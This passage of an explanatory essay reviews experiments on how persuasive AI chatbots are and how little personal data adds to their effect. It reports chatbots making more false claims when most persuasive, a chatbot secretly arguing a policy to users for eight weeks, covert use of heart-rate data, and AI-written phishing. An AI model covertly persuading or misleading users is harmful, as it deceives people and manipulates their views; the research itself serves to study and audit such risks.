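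The researchers personalized the models in several ways. The simplest was to tell the model what the participant thought about the issue and why. They also trained models on earlier conversations paired with participants' opinions and nine facts about them, such as age and party. In the most elaborate version, the chatbot drafted a dozen or more replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, used the same personal information to pick the one most likely to persuade that participant.

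The reward model matters because it learned from how people had responded to arguments, whereas GPT-4 in the earlier experiments had to guess what would convince a certain kind of reader. Tappin and colleagues' model for choosing political videos had also learned from people's responses, and it produced the best targeting result in the research on human campaigns. But none of the personalization methods Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64.

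Other changes to the models made more difference:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks replies, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
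| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them comes from post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Some other gains were smaller for the leading commercial models. A reward model added only 0.63 points, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from size among these models, perhaps because each company trains its models differently.

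Information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model made in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. Each extra claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness. The claims did not have to be true. 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

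Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the estimated shift for the most persuasive combination was 26.5 points. In the first experiment, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

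The 0.43 points measure the value of knowing something about a person before the conversation starts. Any chatbot also learns about people from what they write, and can answer their particular doubts. This tailoring needs no data collected beforehand, and it could explain part of the advantage of conversations over written messages. The advantage could also come from the extra facts that fit into nine minutes of conversation, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. But Argyle and colleagues' six-turn conversations were no more persuasive than a single message.

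Newer models have persuaded people more than real campaign advertising did, in a study that did not test personalization. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments run in 2025 with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, some people talked to a chatbot and others watched either a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees of state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement.

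The chatbots moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated that an advertisement would move it by 5.9 points, using an earlier experiment and adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. They did not vary what the chatbots knew about people, so the results are not evidence that personal data caused the chatbots' larger effect. The format may explain part of the difference, since the chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation and the advertisement lasted a minute at most.

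Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to use information did not always help. The instructions lowered GPT-4.1's average persuasive effect across the two issues from 17.1 points to 12.7. A model's developer may therefore have to test even the techniques that worked best in earlier experiments.

### Donations and advertisements

Participants in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) had to give up money to act on a charity appeal, whereas changing a survey answer costs nothing. They received a bonus of up to ten cents and could keep it or donate any part of it to six cancer charities. Each person saw six tweet-length appeals, some written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and some by human writers. Each appeal was either generic, tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with the opposite profile.

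In the first study, with 658 people, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while appeals based on the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a relative increase of 23%, or about a quarter of a cent per appeal.

AI tailoring may not have produced this gain. Readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's tailored appeals 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic ones 4.94. The study reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first study, and only the human-written appeals were new. The new writers wrote for readers like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. The results don't show that tailoring helped human writers more than it helped GPT-4.5, and the contrast between the two studies could reflect the new writers or chance.

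The appeals also competed for the same money. Each person divided ten cents between themselves and six charities, so a tailored appeal could take money from a generic one without increasing the total donated. That might benefit the charity with the tailored appeal, but it is weaker evidence that tailoring makes people more generous.

Advertising experiments have mostly tested whether AI writes better than people do. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts write advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the AI-written version 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. A second study, with 800 participants, instead used general appeals such as an authority's endorsement or a product's popularity. Participants in that study preferred the AI-written advertisements 59.1% of the time.

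An advertiser might conclude from this that AI is more useful for broad advertising than for personality targeting. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and different advertisements. Neither compared a tailored advertisement with an untailored one, and both measured stated preferences, not purchases. They do suggest that a company can now get personality-tailored advertisements as appealing as an expert's for almost nothing, but the lower cost doesn't make them more effective than a single good advertisement.

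### Hobbies, memories and heart rates

Commercial chatbots now have more information about their users than age, party and religion. They store details of users' jobs, interests and past conversations, and use them in their answers.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested a simple version of this with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented city that was planning flood defences, along with experts' advice on how much money to set aside for risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It made the same arguments to everyone, but for some participants it explained the arguments through their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so.

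The plain version was the most persuasive. When the assistant's tone was neutral, tailoring made it less persuasive, and people's confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less on a 100-point scale. When the assistant also used praise and emojis, tailoring didn't make it less persuasive, but this warm, tailored version still did no better than the plain one. The added references to people's hobbies had nothing to do with flood defences, so they may have diluted the arguments. They may also have made the attempt to persuade more obvious.

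Participants' decisions, however, did not differ detectably between versions of the assistant. Across versions, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Everyone talked to some version of the assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without it.

Yazan and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalization. In a post hoc analysis of three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received no personalized answers and found no significant difference. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but the chatbot personalized every conversation, so the result doesn't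 show whether personalization mattered.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied memory over a longer period. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. A second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's psychology, life events and hobbies. A third group's chatbot had only that day's conversation to draw on.

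After the first day, people in both personalized groups reported being less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The gap then narrowed, and in the questionnaire group it had roughly halved by the fifth day, according to the estimates. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time. Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer any faster.

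On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no memories, only instructions to personalize its answers. The instructions may therefore have put people off, regardless of what information the chatbot had about them.

Two secondary findings about memory are less reassuring. In a separate task at the end of the study, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions, though not more of its impossible ones. The number of personal details they shared also grew faster from day to day, so a system with memory might collect more and more material for later persuasion. But the chatbots in this study were giving advice, not trying to persuade people of a position, and participants used them for five days, whereas many people use an assistant for much longer.

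So far, longer records of people's activity have helped researchers more in predicting whether people will be persuaded than in persuading them. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that finds relevant items in a Reddit user's past activity, summarises them in a profile, and predicts whether a given comment will change that user's view. A persuader could use such predictions to choose between arguments. To test whether that works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either the argument the system chose for them or the argument that works best overall.

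The largest apparent gain comes from a very small experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size after each reply, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants did not learn about this until halfway through the study.

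People's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale with the sensor data than without it (uncertainty range 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of conversations with the data, compared with 26% of those without. The result is notable because the technique used no information about who the person was.

The chatbot in the other conversations lacked both the sensor data and the instructions to adapt, so either could explain the difference. The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the data, in about 68% of its replies compared with 92%. If people find statements more convincing than questions, a developer could get the same benefit without sensors by having the chatbot ask everyone fewer questions. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another participant's heart rate would show whether the adaptation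 itself persuades people.

### Personalization beside the total effect

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined studies that compared language models with human persuaders, and found that the models can match them. That comparison doesn't isolate what personalization adds. The individual experiments give the following range:

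| Experiment | What the model knew | Gain over the untailored version | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | −1.4 points, not significant | 6.2 points untailored |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and views | No clear difference | 2.5 to 4 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and up to nine facts | +0.4 points | 9.4 points on average, 15.9 at best |
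| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts | Odds up 49%, not significant | Odds up 81% compared with a human debater |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | −7 points with a neutral tone | Not measured |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four facts | None, then +2.6% of the bonus | Not measured |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | +0.57 on a seven-point scale | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Not varied | Not measured | 13.6 and 20.3 points |

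Chen and colleagues counted people who moved from opposition or indifference to support, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged how far people moved along a scale, so 20.3 points in one experiment does not mean an effect twice as large as 9.4 points in the other.

In studies that measured both the gain from personalization and the total effect on political opinions in points, the estimated gain ranges from −1.4 to +0.4 and the total effect from 2.5 to 15.9. In the largest experiment, the gain from using personal information was about 5% of the average conversation's effect. Even a gain of one point, which is more than any personalization method in that experiment produced, would be only about a tenth of that effect.

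The share is so small partly because the untailored models are so persuasive. If a political video moves opinion by one point, the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for targeting adds 0.7 points, not far above the 0.43 points that personal information added to a chatbot's effect.

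## How good a guide to AI is the human record?

The human record is a good guide to how much an AI system gains from knowing facts about the person it addresses, but a poor guide to how persuasive the system is overall. Campaigns mostly sent fixed messages to strangers, while a chatbot can write something new for each person, answer objections, learn from replies and keep talking for months. Researchers have tested each of these differences at least briefly, and those that made AI more persuasive did not depend on a detailed model of the individual.

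### The case for relying on the record

If people respond to a message in much the same way, an advanced AI system can gain no more from predicting their responses than a consultant using a spreadsheet can, because better technology doesn't make their responses vary more.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in detail that the human record applies to AI. They trace the fear of AI-personalised messages to stories about Cambridge Analytica, and see it as part of a cycle in which each new technology sets off a similar panic. They conclude that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than familiar problems such as politicians' lies, although one forecast beforehand had warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

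The 2024 elections are weak evidence about whether tailoring works, though, because campaigns hardly tried it, so it could not have changed many votes even if it does work. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and managing events.

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist who wrote *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that humans evolved to check whether a claim is plausible and who is making it, because speakers would have exploited listeners who believed whatever they were told. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that AI would not change the main constraint on persuasion, which is attention, since another thousand articles on an issue make no difference if nobody reads them.

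The human record has also been a better guide to AI results than the expectations of one of the field's leading researchers. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discussed why GPT-4's tailored messages had done no better than generic ones. Hackenburg thought it plausible, "and perhaps even likely", that tailoring would help more in a long conversation, which would give the model more opportunity to use personal information. When he and other colleagues tested conversations, personal information added less than half a point.

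The weakest premise in the case is that people respond alike. Experiments have supported it only for the groups researchers compared, and many of the AI experiments used the same basic facts about people that campaigns already had.

### New messages and better profiles

Language models make tailored messages cheap to produce. Matz and colleagues argue that the models might also write better ones than people do, because people tend to write arguments that they themselves would find persuasive.

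In the formula for the return to targeting, AI increases the number of messages a campaign can choose from. The gain grows slowly with that number, and only if the messages appeal to different people. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4's tailored messages mostly made the same arguments as its generic ones. If people's responses to any two versions of a message correlate at 0.96, the gain from targeting is only a fifth of what it would be with unrelated messages, even with thousands of versions. To do better, a model would have to find different arguments for different people, which is harder than rewording one argument.

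Human campaigns had to guess at people's traits. In the largest AI experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues got their information from the participants themselves, and personalisation still added little. Bad guesses cannot explain that result, which is a reason to doubt that more accurate profiles would bring large gains.

A record of which arguments have moved a person before might help more, and AI companies could collect one from years of conversations. Simon and Altay expect such data to be outdated and incomplete, like the data campaigns use now, because it would miss events outside the chat. They also doubt that AI companies would share it with political parties. If they are right about that, only the companies could use the most detailed profiles to persuade people.

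### Answering objections

Mercier concedes more on this point than on any other. He told 80,000 Hours that an author such as the philosopher Peter Singer cannot answer each reader's counterarguments in a book, and would presumably be far more persuasive in person. If AI improves on existing persuasion, Mercier expects it to do so through this kind of personalisation, though he doubts that people would give it enough time.

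Fixed advertisements cannot answer objections, so human conversation is a better comparison for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison directly. British participants discussed a policy by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

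| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its advantage over them, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Experience with skilled human persuaders would therefore have predicted the slower AI's effect well.

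The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the effect. The claims may not be the whole cause, since long, rapid replies also leave people less time to think of counterarguments.

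The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the argument a particular person finds convincing. This would give the AI some of the benefit of targeting without knowing anything about the person. A chatbot that can present ten arguments has less need to know which one will work than a campaign with room for only one. Inexpensive AI conversation might therefore make personal data less valuable to a persuader.

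### Learning from replies

A company that runs a chatbot gets feedback that campaigns lack, because it sees every reply users send. In principle, it could use this feedback to improve both its general arguments and its predictions about individuals.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train the reward model that picked their chatbots' replies. This raised a small open-source model's effect from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

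Much of what the reward model learned was probably useful with everyone. It led the open-source chatbots to make more factual claims, and it gained little from personal information. The researchers also asked participants for their opinions before and after each conversation, which gave them information a company would usually lack. Ordinary users don't report how far a chatbot has moved their views on a tax policy, but they do buy things and make donations, so feedback might improve AI selling and fundraising sooner than it improves political persuasion.

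### Months of contact

The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that an AI companion might influence people the way an opinionated spouse does. Simon and Altay reply that spouses seem to change each other's politics very little. Couples agree mainly because people choose partners who share their views. Where couples do grow more alike, shared circumstances such as having children or buying a home may explain it better than argument. But few people spend years trying to change their partner's politics, while a company could instruct a chatbot to pursue one political aim with every user.

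Long contact with a user could give a chatbot more chances to raise a subject and make it more persuasive by building trust. In a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, Mercier writes that changing people's minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust", proven expertise and sound arguments. An assistant that someone uses every day might eventually have all three.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of prolonged contact with a chatbot on 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, which was built to resemble commercial assistants. The researchers asked those who already used AI to bring a document from their old assistant describing their preferences. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's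 view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

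The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

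The experiment is good evidence about what happens when a company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of months of persuasion, because the average user heard only two or three brief arguments. Velez and colleagues also kept the chatbot restrained to avoid suspicion, and did not train it to persuade. A companion that someone chooses to discuss politics with every evening would be a different case.

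Repeated conversations might also stop the effects from fading. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers don't know whether further conversations would have sustained the AI's effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) introduces a dataset that could help answer the question. The data come from people who discussed a single topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks.

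Some evidence suggests that memory changes how people see a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which an AI's access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, although it didn't make the AI more appealing. That result doesn't show whether people are more easily persuaded by an AI they regard as a friend.

### Canvassers, therapists and con artists

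Canvassing is a closer match to a persuasive chatbot than advertising is, because in both cases one persuader adapts to one person. Kalla and Broockman found that canvassing close to general elections had an average effect of about zero, but Mercier points to an experiment in which 20-minute doorstep conversations about transgender rights had a small, discernible effect. How far people move evidently depends on whether they have already made up their minds, as well as on the format.

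The median canvasser in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. In a further test, canvassers from the same firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. However, the canvassers had to type, which removed whatever advantage they gain from their voice and presence on a doorstep.

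AI doesn't seem to persuade people by imitating good canvassers. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to use deep canvassing, a technique based on listening without judgment and exchanging personal experiences. These models were less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Salespeople and therapists also adapt to individuals, and therapists do so over many meetings. But customers have often come to buy something, and therapy clients usually want to change, so the results that salespeople and therapists get would probably overstate what an AI could do with an unwelcome political message. Those results may be a better guide to AI that people consult for advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

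A swindler can make a living even if nearly everyone refuses, while a political party that persuades one voter in a thousand will usually still lose. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how a well-dressed stranger once persuaded Mercier to lend him 20 euros for a taxi by saying he was a doctor late for an urgent appointment. He left a card with a phone number that nobody answered.

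Traditions of Conflict argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested deception works. AI could make some deception easier to personalise. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system searched the web for information about each target and used it to write a phishing email, which tries to trick the target into clicking a link. Such an email can work without changing the target's opinions, as long as it looks like something they were expecting. Details about their work or colleagues can help with that, so personal data may be more useful to a fraudster than to a campaign.

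### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue from the human record often combine three claims: that more detailed models of individuals add little to persuasion, that AI persuasion as a whole is weak, and that AI influence is harmless. The record is evidence mainly about the first claim, on which it is consistent with most of the AI experiments.

The human record is a much weaker guide to the total strength of AI persuasion, because a 30-second advertisement is so unlike a long conversation. AI is clearly persuasive when people discuss an issue with it. Its influence in ordinary life depends on how often they do. Velez and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for nearly 6%. These shares could rise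 as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives.

Whether AI influence is harmful depends partly on how it works. Stafford is relaxed about persuasion that relies on facts and evidence, which he considers the normal way people change their minds. But in the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. In the study of expert persuaders, whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

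Targeting can also do harm without being especially persuasive. Lewandowsky and colleagues object that it uses personal data without consent and lets politicians make incompatible promises to different groups without anyone noticing. They also describe clinics that sold unproven cancer treatments and advertised to people searching for leading cancer hospitals. Those searches let the clinics find people when they were desperate, without a psychological profile.

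Small effects can still decide an election. Suppose five million people vote, and half of them use the same assistant. If it moves 1% of its users from one candidate to the other, 25,000 people switch and the lead changes by 50,000 votes. Velez and colleagues found a one-point effect, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true figure could be zero or large enough to matter.

Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, and Mercier expects such competition to prevent any one view from gaining much advantage. If two parties run equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same voters equally often, their effects should roughly cancel out. Personal data would then matter more than its small average effect suggests, because better data would be the only advantage left. That advantage would still be small if personalisation added only as much as it has in experiments so far.

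Competition protects users less when the persuader is the company that makes the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. A user who relies on one assistant may never hear a rival chatbot's reply.

Hidden persuasion leaves evidence in the chatbot's answers. In the eight-week experiment, users were slightly more likely to think the persuasive version was trying to influence them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could give a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for political changes in its answers. If the chatbot tailored its persuasion, auditors using a single test account might miss it, so they would have to pose as users of many different kinds.
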